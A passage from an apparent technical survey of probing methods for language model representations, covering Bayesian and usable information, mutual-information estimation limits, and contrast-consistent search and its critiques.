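Usable information describes the best probe in a family, however many examples it takes to find it. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, measure what a probe can extract after seeing a particular set of N labelled examples, d_N. The probe starts with a prior, a distribution over its possible weights, and updates it on the examples. Their Bayesian mutual information is

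I_θ(R → T | d_N) = H_θ(T | d_N) − H_θ(T | R, d_N),

where both terms are cross-entropies, the first for predictions made without the vector and the second for predictions made with it.

With the chosen prior, this quantity is zero before the probe has seen any examples. As N grows, it approaches the true mutual information if the probe can represent the true probabilities, and usable information otherwise. In between, it can be negative when a poorly trained probe predicts worse with the vector than without it. A negative value therefore no longer contradicts the theory.

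Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes on 50 sample sizes in each of four languages, from a single example to the whole treebank. For English dependencies, BERT and related models gave negative values when there were few examples, while fastText stayed positive. They attribute the negative values to overfitting, because BERT's vectors have many dimensions and the prior constrained the probe only weakly. With more data, ALBERT's vectors were the most informative in English. In Basque, Marathi and Turkish, multilingual BERT's vectors were roughly as informative as fastText's about parts of speech, which agrees with the small gains in the earlier study.

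The researcher must choose the prior, the probe and the number of examples. Reporting the whole curve of probe performance against number of examples avoids having to choose a number, but two curves can cross, so one representation may be better with 100 examples and another with 10,000. The online code combines the curve into one number by adding up the probe's losses as the number of training examples increases. Pimentel and Cotterell object that this total grows without limit as the dataset grows, whereas Bayesian mutual information converges to a fixed value.

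### What current studies use

Most current work still trains a simple probe and reports its accuracy. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) calls linear probes the default tool, and the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) recommends control tasks and tests of whether the model uses the information a probe finds. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) is typical in comparing layers by the accuracy of a linear probe. These studies in effect choose a linear family of probes but score it by accuracy instead of bits.

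In *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021) defend such comparisons by arguing that the goal is only to find out which of two vectors contains more linguistic information. They use vectors of the same size and probes of the same capacity, so they attribute any difference in score to the vectors. By the theorem, however, the difference may still be that the information is easier to extract from one vector than from the other.

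Of the three alternatives, description length and usable information appear in recent studies. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) uses the online code with a control task on a model of time series. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measures usable information between a model's own vectors, and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses it to compare representations. None of these studies uses the Bayesian measure. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) still reports the original lower bound, alongside accuracy, for models that process images and text.

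Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns the data-processing inequality into part of the measurement. Garg estimates a floor, which is how well simple inputs predict the property, and a ceiling, which is how well the full input predicts it. The result is the share of the distance between them that the probe covers:

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg tested this on small models that combine the results of several imaginary studies. When the data changed, the share of variance that a probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data contained less information about the property. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, while U rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82, so the vectors had not become worse.

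The researcher has to choose which simple inputs set the floor, and U comes out too high if the ceiling is estimated too low. Garg also reexamined four well-known claims about language models, including that they represent geography and the truth of statements. Some claims held up against a floor computed from the text alone, but the text largely explained others.

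## Mutual information when there are no labels

Pimentel and colleagues measured how much information a vector carries about a gold tag, so they needed the tags. Without tags, a researcher can only measure mutual information between things that are already available, such as a vector and its cluster, a word and its context, or two sets of vectors. Maximising this mutual information may not single out any particular structure, and measuring it reliably can take more data than anyone has.

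### Every equal division scores the same

Suppose a probe sorts vectors into K clusters, and training maximises the mutual information between a vector X and its cluster C:

I(X; C) = H(C) − H(C | X).

If the probe assigns each vector to a single cluster with certainty, knowing the vector leaves no uncertainty about the cluster, so H(C | X) = 0. If the K clusters are also equally large, H(C) = log₂ K, its highest possible value. The mutual information is then log₂ K, regardless of which vectors are grouped together.

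Eight points lie on a line, four near 0 and four near 10. There are 35 ways to split them into two sets of four. Only one of these splits separates the two groups, but all 35 have exactly one bit of mutual information. If the groups had two and six points instead, the correct split would have only 0.81 bits, less than any of the 35 equal splits, all of which would be wrong.

Ohl, Mattei and Precioso (2025), in *A tutorial on discriminative clustering and mutual information*, show this with points drawn from three separate clouds. When training could set each point's cluster directly, it produced clusters of equal size that had nothing to do with the clouds. Letting points belong partly to several clusters does not help, because assigning each point to a single cluster can already reach the maximum mutual information. Geiger and Amjad (2016), in *Hard Clusters Maximize Mutual Information*,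 prove the same for several related objectives. This is also why the entropy terms in latent subclass learning could not by themselves pick out persons or dates.

The choice among equal divisions therefore depends on the probe's form and its inputs. A probe that can cut the line at only one place has one way to halve the eight points, which is the right one if there are two groups of four. If the groups have two and six points, the same probe cuts through the larger group. Ohl, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Generalised Mutual Information for Discriminative Clustering*, give a similar example with two overlapping clouds, where a sharp boundary in the wrong place scores as well as the right one if it splits the data evenly. They propose objectives that use the distances between points and so favour clusters of nearby points. For word vectors, this brings back the problem of k-means, since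 the nearest vectors may share a spelling or a topic instead of a word class.

Mutual information between two sets of vectors leaves just as much undetermined. In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) gave one network the top halves of images of handwritten digits and another the bottom halves. They trained both to maximise an estimate of the mutual information between their outputs. In one experiment the networks were invertible, so they could not lose information, and the true mutual information stayed the same throughout training.

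Training still changed how useful the outputs were. A linear classifier recognised about 85% of the digits from the raw pixels of the top half, and more from the trained network's outputs. The researchers then trained another invertible network to make the classifier fail, and the classifier's accuracy fell below its level for raw pixels. Mutual information was already at its maximum in both networks, so the improvement with the first must have come from the way the estimator and the network interacted.

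### Words and their contexts

A second variable can decide between equal divisions of a vocabulary. Suppose "dog", "cat", "eat" and "sleep" are equally common, "dog" and "cat" occur only after "the", and "eat" and "sleep" occur only after "they". There are three ways to split the four words into two pairs. If "dog" and "cat" form one cluster, the preceding word determines the cluster, and the mutual information between them is 1 bit. If "dog" is paired with "eat" or "sleep", the cluster is independent of the preceding word, and the mutual information is zero.

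Stratos (2018), in *Mutual Information Maximization for Simple and Accurate Part-Of-Speech Induction*, applied this idea to English. It is the earlier method that SyntDEC outperformed on ten languages, and it learns from raw text instead of a language model's vectors. One small network sees a word y, such as "keys", and gives each label z a probability q(z | y). Another sees only the context x, the two words on either side ("had these … in my"), and gives each label a probability p(z | x). Training maximises

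J = H(Z) − H(q, p),

where H(Z) is the entropy of the labels over the whole text, and H(q, p) is the average cross-entropy, −Σ q(z | y) log₂ p(z | x). The second term rewards labels that the context network can predict. On its own it would be satisfied if every word had the same label, which the first term prevents.

J is a lower bound on I(X; Z), the mutual information between context and label, because the context network's cross-entropy, like a probe's, is never below the true uncertainty H(Z | X).

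With 45 labels on the Penn Treebank, the method reached a many-to-one accuracy of 78.1% on average over ten runs. K-means on GloVe vectors, an older kind with one vector per word form, reached 32.6%. Stratos also took the best model, at 80.1%, and changed one thing at a time:

| Version | Many-to-one accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Best model | 80.1 |
| One word of context on each side | 75.9 |
| Three words of context on each side | 75.9 |
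| Training on one sentence at a time | 72.4 |
| Starting from GloVe vectors | 67.6 |
| No access to spelling | 65.6 |

All these versions maximise the same kind of quantity. Removing the part of the word network that reads letters lowers accuracy by 14.5 points, to 65.6%. Brown clustering, a 1992 method that maximises the mutual information between the clusters of neighbouring words without using spelling, has the same accuracy. Much of the match with the treebank therefore comes from giving the network English word endings. The objective does not specify that endings matter, or that two words of context are better than three.

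Stratos used the treebank's gold tags to set the number of labels and to choose the settings, including the width of the context, that gave the highest accuracy. The same settings also worked beyond the English treebank, beating the best earlier method by an average of 4.7 points on the ten languages. But the final label depends on the word alone, so the method finds classes of word forms and uses context only to help decide which forms belong together.

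A second objective in the same study maximised the mutual information between the two networks' predicted labels, but reached only 48.8% because of how training estimated it. Computing this mutual information requires the frequency of each label in the whole text, but training estimates these frequencies from small batches of words. Stratos proved that errors in these estimates distort this objective much more than they distort J. J worked with batches of 80 words, while the other objective did not reliably improve until the batches had about 10,000.

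### A limit on what samples can prove

Stratos's labels carry at most log₂ 45 ≈ 5.49 bits, so there is little information to measure. Two sets of vectors may share far more. A common way to estimate how much is to train a network T to give high scores to real pairs (x, y) and low scores to mismatched ones, made by shuffling. MINE, short for Mutual Information Neural Estimation, maximises

average of T over real pairs − ln(average of e^T over mismatched pairs).

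With exact averages, this estimate never exceeds the true mutual information. It is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The second average is hard to estimate from a sample, because a mismatched pair that occurs once in a billion draws can dominate it if the pair's score is high enough, and a sample of a million will probably not contain that pair.

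McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that no cleverer formula can avoid this. Let p be the distribution of real pairs and q that of mismatched pairs. The mutual information is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q. Suppose a method produces a lower bound on this divergence from N samples of q, and that the bound is correct at least 99% of the time for any two distributions. The proof compares q with a slightly altered distribution,

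q̃ = (1 − 1/N) q + (1/N) p,

in which each mismatched pair has a one-in-N chance of being replaced by a real one.

- No pair is more than N times as likely under p as under q̃, so the divergence from p to q̃ is at most log₂ N bits.
- The chance that N draws from q̃ contain no replaced pair is (1 − 1/N)^N, which is at least 1/4. Such a sample looks exactly like a sample from q.
- If the method reported more than log₂ N bits on over 4% of samples from q, it would do so on over 1% of samples from q̃, where that answer is wrong.

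The method therefore also reports more than log₂ N bits for q in at most 4% of cases, however large the true value is, even if the researcher knows p exactly. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) states the same limit for methods that have only samples from both distributions. Certifying 30 bits in this way takes at least 2³⁰ samples, about a billion.

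The altered distribution q̃ is usually not a distribution of independently drawn pairs, so a method designed only for mutual information need not account for it. For such methods, McAllester and Stratos prove a looser limit of 2 ln N + 5 nats. They start from the fact that the mutual information between two discrete variables cannot exceed the entropy of either one. If a variable has very many rare values, a sample of N will rarely contain the same rare value twice. The sample then looks the same as one from a variable with only some multiple of N² values, whose entropy is about 2 ln N plus a constant.

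| Samples | Limit for any two distributions (bits) | Limit for mutual information only (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 27.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 47.1 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 29.9 | 67.0 |

Under the looser limit, 30 bits requires a minimum of only about 2,700 samples, though the theorem does not guarantee that any method succeeds with so few. Both limits grow with the logarithm of N, so a few hundred bits is infeasible under either.

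These limits don't affect parts of speech, because twelve tags carry at most log₂ 12 ≈ 3.58 bits and even the stricter limit allows 4 bits with 16 samples. But there are 20¹⁸ ways to connect 20 words in a tree, so a tree could in principle carry up to 78 bits, although grammar rules out most of the possibilities.

Detecting that two variables are related is also much easier than proving that they share a lot of information. Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025) show in *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information* that for two variables with d values each, distinguishing zero mutual information from at least ε takes roughly d/ε samples when ε is small, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For two sets of 45 clusters and a threshold of 0.1, d/ε is 450.

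The theorem covers only methods that must work for every distribution. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) analyses a case in which a few hidden variables account for all the dependence between two long vectors. The number of samples required then depends on the number of hidden variables instead of the length of the vectors. If language models' vectors have this structure, large values of mutual information may be measurable, but the estimate is reliable only to the extent that this assumption holds.

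### Subtracting two entropies

McAllester and Stratos propose an estimator that gives up the guarantee. They write the mutual information as H(X) − H(X | Y) and train one model to predict x without y and another to predict x from y. The estimate is the first model's cross-entropy minus the second's. Each cross-entropy is an average of prediction losses, so a moderate sample can estimate it well even when its value is large.

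The test used pairs of 128-dimensional vectors whose true mutual information could be calculated. Every method received 128 pairs at each of 3,000 training steps. Contrastive predictive coding, in the third column, trains a network to identify the vector paired with x among 128 candidates.

| True value (bits) | MINE | Contrastive predictive coding | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
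| 26.6 | 13.5 | 7.0 | 26.5 |
| 153.3 | 49.9 | 7.0 | 150.3 |

Finding one partner among 128 candidates takes only log₂ 128 = 7 bits, so contrastive predictive coding cannot give an estimate of mutual information above this. The limit also affects what a network learns from training on the objective. Ozair and colleagues found that when two images share a lot of information, the network often represents only a few of their properties, because these are enough to find the partner.

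The difference of entropies is clearly the most accurate here, but the test was favourable. The researchers tuned every method's settings using the true answer, and the data came from a normal distribution, which is easy to model. For real text there is no true answer to compare with. The researchers estimated 120 bits between related news articles and 55 bits between English sentences and their German translations. Shuffled pairs gave −2.4 and −2.6 bits. Mutual information cannot be negative, so the estimates for shuffled pairs were too low by at least that much.

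Each cross-entropy exceeds the true entropy by its own model's error, so the difference can be too high or too low, like the gains that Pimentel and colleagues estimated with two probes. A much better model of news articles might show that an article on its own is more predictable than the first cross-entropy suggests, and 120 bits would then be too high. Ni and Lotz (2025), in *A Neural Difference-of-Entropies Estimator for Mutual Information*, use one network for both terms and switch off the connections from y to compute the first. Sharing a network may make the two errors more similar, so that more of the error cancels, but the estimate is still not guaranteed to be an upper or lower bound.

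*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of mutual information estimators: older methods based on distances between points, methods like MINE, and a newer one based on diffusion models. Each kind did best on some of the tests. A researcher measuring the information in a model's vectors therefore has to choose an estimator without knowing which test their data resemble.

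### Bird's Eye

In *Bird's Eye*, Hou and Sachan (2021) designed a method to measure how much of a sentence's whole structure BERT's vectors contain. The method faces the problems of both choice and estimation. They used dependency trees from the Penn Treebank, without the direction or names of the links, and Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) graphs, which connect the concepts in a sentence and leave out articles, plurals and tenses. People annotated both, so the method depends on gold labels, although it trains no classifier to predict them.

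Hou and Sachan first converted the graph into vectors with a method called DeepWalk. It starts 100 random walks of length 10 at each word, moving along the links, and learns a 128-number vector for each word from the words that occur near it on these walks. Linked words tend to get similar vectors. To check how much of the graph's structure the vectors kept, they trained classifiers to tell from two words' graph vectors whether the words were linked. The vectors preserved most of the structure, but not in a simple form. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a classifier with three hidden layers scored 0.98 for trees and 0.93 for AMR, while a linear one scored 0.56 for both.

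They then used MINE's formula to estimate the mutual information between each word's BERT vector X and its graph vector Z. The raw values for trees and AMR are not comparable, because the two kinds of graph may contain different amounts of information. Hou and Sachan therefore placed each estimate between two controls:

score = [Î(X; Z) − Î(R; Z)] / [Î(Z; Z) − Î(R; Z)].

R is a random vector, so it should share no information with the graph, and the estimate was almost zero. Î(Z; Z) represents the most information any vector could contain about the graph.

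BERT scored high on dependency trees and lower on AMR. Its tree scores declined in the upper layers, especially in the larger BERT, while its AMR scores stayed about level. Two kinds of context-free vector scored clearly lower than BERT on trees but only slightly lower on AMR. Much of the AMR score may therefore come from word identity rather than from any representation of how the concepts connect.

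The top of the scale, set by the upper control, depends on how much noise Hou and Sachan chose to add and how much information the estimator can detect. A continuous vector shares infinitely many bits with itself, so they added a little noise to one of the copies. If the graph vectors vary in all 128 dimensions, halving that noise adds about 128 bits to the true value. The upper control therefore does not support their reading of the score as the percentage of the structure that the vectors encode.

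Their test of the estimator suggests that the scale also differs between the two structures. They mixed the graph vectors with increasing amounts of noise and estimated how much information about the originals remained. The estimate fell steadily, as it should, but with equal parts of vector and noise, 38.6% remained for trees and 20.4% for AMR. The lower scores for AMR are therefore weak evidence that BERT encodes less of it. Comparisons between layers are safer because all layers share the same controls. But if every layer's vectors identify the sentence, a decline between layers can only mean that the information is harder for the estimator to extract.

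It is also unclear which properties of a tree the estimate reflects. DeepWalk learned the vectors for each sentence separately, so the same coordinate may mean different things in two sentences. The vectors of a sentence together still determine which words are linked, but the estimator processes one word at a time, and a single vector may contain little information beyond how many neighbours the word has.

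Hou and Sachan argue that their method avoids a weakness of ordinary probes. When they trained classifiers to predict the links from BERT's vectors, the scores depended mainly on how many hidden layers the classifier had, and the ranking of the kinds of link changed with that number. Their estimator is also a neural network, but they follow Pimentel and colleagues in keeping whichever network gives the highest lower bound on mutual information, so they consider its size less of a problem.

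This reasoning requires a real lower bound, and Hou and Sachan's procedure doesn't guarantee one. They computed the estimate on the same sentences that trained the network, so a larger network could raise it by memorising pairs. They also computed it one sentence at a time, which tends to make it too high. Suppose the average of e^T is 1 in one sentence and 9 in another. The formula should subtract ln 5 ≈ 1.61, but averaging the two sentences' logarithms subtracts only (ln 1 + ln 9)/2 ≈ 1.10. Hou and Sachan acknowledge that small batches cause errors and used a low learning rate to limit them. They also relied on MINE's reputation for working in high dimensions, but McAllester and Stratos had found a mistake in the proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples.

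An extension called Worm's Eye adds noise only to the graph vectors of certain words, such as plural nouns, and measures how far the mutual information estimate falls. Among five common tags, the estimate fell most for singular proper nouns and least for plural nouns. Hou and Sachan conclude that BERT encodes more syntactic information about proper nouns. This result depends on the same estimator, and on gold tags to choose which words get noise. Estimating the information in much larger batches, on sentences the network had not seen, would show how much of either result holds.

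## Using the opposition of a statement and its negation in place of labels

Exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, so a probe for truth must give them opposite answers. A researcher can check this without knowing which of the two is true. The requirement is narrower than maximising mutual information, which does not determine which division of the data a method will find. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used it to train a probe in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, and called the method contrast-consistent search (CCS). Much of the later work on CCS concerns other properties that meet the same requirement.

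### How CCS works

CCS starts from a set of yes-or-no questions. The researcher turns each question into a contrast pair by adding "Yes" to one copy and "No" to the other, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The language model processes both texts, and the researcher keeps the vector of the last token in each, x⁺ for "Yes" and x⁻ for "No".

The most obvious difference between the two vectors is that one comes from a text ending in "Yes" and the other from a text ending in "No". A probe that responded only to this word would give opposite answers for the two texts in every pair, but it would answer "yes" to every question. Burns and colleagues therefore normalise the vectors by subtracting the average "Yes" vector from each "Yes" vector, and the average "No" vector from each "No" vector. This removes whatever all the "Yes" texts have in common, and likewise for the "No"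 texts. The difference between true and false texts remains only if the answer is "yes" for some questions and "no" for others.

The probe is linear. It computes p(x) = σ(θ·x + b), where θ is a direction, b is a number and σ is the logistic function, and p(x) is meant to be the probability that the text is true. The loss for one pair is

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term measures consistency, since the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second rewards confidence, since one of the two should be close to 0.

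| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CCS needs both terms because a probe could reach zero loss on the consistency term alone by outputting 0.5 for every statement, or on the confidence term alone by outputting 0 for every statement. To answer a question, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). If p(x⁺) is 0.9 and p(x⁻) is 0.2, the average is 0.85, which counts as "yes".

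A confident probe that gets every question right has the same loss as one that gets every question wrong, so the loss cannot determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both readings against the gold labels and kept the more accurate one, so no probe could score below 50%. They also describe a way to tell the ends apart without labels, using statements joined by "and", but they did not use it in their evaluations. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false output from language models, still uses labels for this step when it runs CCS.

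### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten data sets with six models, all now old. The tasks included judging the sentiment of a review, identifying the topic of a text and choosing the more plausible ending of a story. On average, CCS was 4 percentage points more accurate than zero-shot prompting, which means asking the model the question and taking the answer it gives the higher probability. They adjusted the zero-shot method so that it chose both answers equally often.

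| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Principal component analysis | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 70.1 |
| Supervised probe | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 |

The averages leave out the sixth model, T0, because its training included nine of the ten data sets. Most of CCS's lead comes from T5, and without that model the lead would be less than two points.

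Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which a set of points varies most. Burns and colleagues applied it to the differences x⁺ − x⁻ and took the sign of each difference along that direction as the answer. This method uses the contrast pairs but not the CCS loss, and its accuracy was within about a point of that of CCS.

Two further experiments tested whether CCS finds something more general than the wording of one data set or the model's own answers. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews was right 71.8% of the time on average when applied to other data sets, which is good evidence that the direction isn't specific to one task. The other experiment put wrongly answered questions before each new question. This lowered UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed at about 83%. Burns and colleagues found that correctly answered questions in the same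 place had a similar effect, so the unusual format may have caused the drop, and the result doesn't establish that the vectors held the truth while the model's output followed the bad examples.

Burns and colleagues also used gold labels to select the questions so that both answers were equally common, and the normalisation depends on a mixture of answers.

### Any property of the questions will do

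Burns and colleagues argued that few features of a model other than truth would satisfy the consistency conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy these conditions perfectly.

Take any such property, for example whether the question has an even number of letters. Let h be 1 for questions that have it and 0 for the others, and define a probe by p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The two terms of the loss are then

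[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0 and min{h, 1 − h}² = 0,

because either h or 1 − h is always 0. The loss is the lowest possible, and the probe's averaged answer is h. It reports whether the number of letters is even.

A second theorem covers probes that are less than fully confident. For any set of questions, replacing both probabilities with one minus themselves reverses the probe's answers. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, they become 0.1 and 0.8, and the consistency term stays at 0.01. The confidence term falls from 0.04 to 0.01, but only because the original formula lowers the loss for probabilities near 0 and not for those near 1. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this by taking the smallest of p(x⁺), p(x⁻) and one minus each of them. The original and reversed probes then both have a loss of 0.02. With the corrected formula, any probe can be turned into one that gives any desired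 set of answers with the same loss.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. The probe in CCS is linear, so it can detect only properties that the vectors represent along a direction, and having an even number of letters is probably not one of them. As with mutual information, the form of the probe, the vectors and the starting point determine which of the equally good solutions training reaches. A low loss is therefore no evidence that a probe has found truth, and only experiments can show what it has found.

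### Random words and a character's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues added distracting properties to the texts and checked which property the probes picked up. They used Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5, and a version of T5 further trained to follow instructions, and ran each method with 50 random seeds.

In the simplest experiment, the texts were film reviews followed by the claim that the sentiment was "positive" or "negative". The researchers added the word "Banana" to both texts in a random half of the pairs and "Shed" to both texts in the rest. On Chinchilla, sentiment accuracy fell to about 50% for CCS, PCA and k-means. PCA and k-means separated the "Banana" reviews from the "Shed" reviews instead. The results for CCS varied with the seed, and many of its runs separated the two words perfectly. A supervised probe could still classify the sentiment, so the vectors still contained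 that information.

The same words did less harm on a data set about the topics of texts, where the correct answer accounted for more of the variation than the added word did. PCA and k-means still found the correct answer there, which fits the explanation that these methods find the most prominent feature, whether or not that feature is truth.

A more realistic distraction was a character's opinion. The text described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and stated that she thought the review was positive or negative, with her opinion chosen at random. The methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, though with the instruction-trained T5 this happened only after the text had repeated her opinion several times. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, the probes may not have tracked an opinion at all, but only detected whether the last word of the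 text repeated the word in Alice's sentence.

To rule out such cues, a further experiment left out Alice's view of the text being classified. Examples at the start showed her avoiding the answer "company" because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS runs on Chinchilla gave the wrong topic for texts about companies, as Alice would, and the right one for most other texts. PCA and k-means were still mostly right. This is the weakest of the three results, because Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, could not reproduce it on three other models.

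Even without an added distraction, the wording of the prompt matters. On questions that invite common misconceptions, Chinchilla's vectors gave better results when the prompt included an instruction to take each question literally, especially with PCA and k-means. The pattern was not clear in other models. Without labels, a researcher could not know which wording to prefer.

CCS and PCA also gave the same answer more often than two independent methods of equal accuracy would. For example, two methods that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of questions if their errors were unrelated. The higher agreement suggests that CCS and PCA find nearly the same direction and that the logical conditions add little. It does not show what the direction represents, since two good probes for truth would also make the same errors wherever the model is mistaken.

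### Normalising within clusters

"Banana" appears in both texts of a pair, so it is not obvious how a method that looks for opposites could find it. Laurito and colleagues explain it by interactions between features. Suppose that, along some direction, the word "positive" or "negative" leaves a stronger trace before "Banana" than before "Shed":

| Pair | Before normalisation (positive, negative) | After normalisation (positive, negative) |
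|---|---|---|
| Ending in "Banana" | +3, −3 | +1, −1 |
| Ending in "Shed" | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |

With equal numbers of "Banana" and "Shed" pairs, the average is +2 for the "positive" texts and −2 for the "negative" ones. Subtracting these averages leaves values that are opposite within each pair and reversed between "Banana" and "Shed". These values satisfy the consistency condition exactly, but they encode only which word came last.

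To remove such distractions, Laurito and colleagues' Cluster-Norm normalises each group of similar texts separately. It averages the two vectors of each pair and clusters the pairs by these averages. Within each cluster, it then subtracts the mean "positive" vector from the "positive" vectors and the mean "negative" vector from the "negative" ones. In the example, the "Banana" cluster has means of +3 and −3, so subtracting them removes the distraction completely. Every pair contains one true text and one false one, so averaging the pair before clustering is meant to keep truth from affecting the clusters. The clustering algorithm also determines the number of clusters automatically.

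They tested the remedy on Mistral-7B with film reviews. The table gives the percentage of reviews whose sentiment each probe identified correctly.

| Distraction | CCS | CCS with Cluster-Norm | PCA | PCA with Cluster-Norm | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's opinion | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |

Cluster-Norm clearly helps against random words. The result for Alice's opinion is harder to interpret, because few of the original CCS probes on Mistral had learned her opinion, although most had also missed the sentiment. Cluster-Norm barely changed the effect of prompt wording. On a set of true and false claims, CCS scored 66% with a plain prompt and 76% with one that attributed the answers to a careful professor, and Cluster-Norm changed these scores by at most one percentage point.

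The remedy also assumes that the average of a pair carries no information about the answer. This may not hold for reviews, since both texts of a pair contain the whole review. If the favourable reviews formed a separate cluster, "positive" would be the true answer for every review in it, and normalisation would remove the signal for truth along with the distracting feature. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and write that it seems to hold in practice.

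### Solving for the direction without a random start

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) examines how much each term of the CCS loss contributes. Probes were trained on Llama-2-7B with the corrected confidence term, using 30 seeds and five data sets on which CCS works well. Average accuracy was 87–100% with both terms, 81–100% with the confidence term alone, and only 60–70% with the consistency term alone. The consistency term, which expresses the opposition between a statement and its negation, therefore contributes much less than the confidence term, which was supposed to prevent a useless solution.

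A direction can be consistent simply because the vectors hardly vary along it. Every probability is then close to 0.5, so each pair adds up to about 1. The confidence term favours directions with a lot of variation instead, even when the property that distinguishes the two texts is not prominent.

Schouten and Bloem propose to look for directions whose consistency is high relative to their variation. Let a and b be the positions of the two normalised vectors of a pair along a direction. If the pair is consistent, a + b is close to zero. They compare the variation of this sum with that of the separate positions:

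Σ(a + b)² − Σ(a² + b²) = 2 Σ ab.

The best direction makes this as negative as possible. A pair at +3 and −3 contributes −18, while a pair at +0.1 and −0.1 contributes only −0.02, so a direction that gives scores near zero gains almost nothing. Finding the best direction is an eigenproblem, a standard calculation with an exact solution. It has no random start, so the result no longer depends on the seed, and it also ranks all the other directions.

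PCA on the differences maximises Σ(a − b)² instead, which also rewards directions in which the two vectors vary a lot without being opposites. A pair at +7 and 0 counts for 49 under PCA, more than the 36 for a pair at +3 and −3, but for nothing in the eigenproblem. Schouten and Bloem think that this is probably why PCA failed on three data sets when they took the vectors from the full stop after the answer:

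| Data set | CCS, median of 30 seeds (%) | PCA (%) | Eigenproblem (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 92 | 56 | 93 |
| Locations of cities | 98 | 51 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 53 | 93 |

PCA matched CCS on all three when the vectors came from the answer word itself. Whether PCA does about as well as CCS therefore depends on which token the vectors come from.

The eigenproblem matched CCS where CCS was reliable, and scored between CCS's best and worst runs where CCS varied. For example, on a data set about whether one sentence follows from another, CCS scored from 49% to 90% depending on the seed, and the eigenproblem scored 82%.

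Both methods did little better than guessing on COPA, a data set in which the task is to choose the more plausible cause or effect of an event. Schouten and Bloem read the examples at the extremes of the top direction and found that it separated pleasant outcomes from unpleasant ones. The second direction was right 70% of the time, slightly more often than the best of the 30 CCS runs. PCA's second direction did equally well, so the gain came from using the second direction instead of the first. A researcher would need labels to know that the second one was better.

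The eigenvalues measure how strongly each direction meets the criterion, and they can be used to detect some problems without labels. On data sets where CCS was reliable, the first eigenvalue was much larger than the rest. Where CCS varied with the seed, several eigenvalues were similar in size, which suggests that the two texts of a pair differed in more than one respect. This check would miss a single strong distraction such as "Banana", because that would also produce one eigenvalue larger than the rest.

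### Putting "not" into the statement

Most of these contrast pairs differ only in the answer at the end, so they don't test whether a probe handles negation inside a statement. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) developed a check for this in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*. They paired statements expressing a harmful belief about a group of people with safe ones. In some pairs one statement is the other with "not" added, and in others the two have different wording. They made two versions of each statement, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", so an ordinary CCS probe gives four probabilities per pair.

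Their contradiction index measures how far the probe accepts or rejects both statements at once:

CI = p(safe, yes) · p(harmful, yes) + p(safe, no) · p(harmful, no).

The index is 0.77 when the "yes" probabilities are 0.85 and 0.88 and the "no" probabilities are 0.15 and 0.12. It falls to 0.20 when the "yes" probabilities are 0.92 and 0.14 and the "no" probabilities are 0.08 and 0.86. A companion score, polar consistency, is close to zero when one statement is accepted and the other rejected, and negative when the probe's preference reverses between "Yes" and "No".

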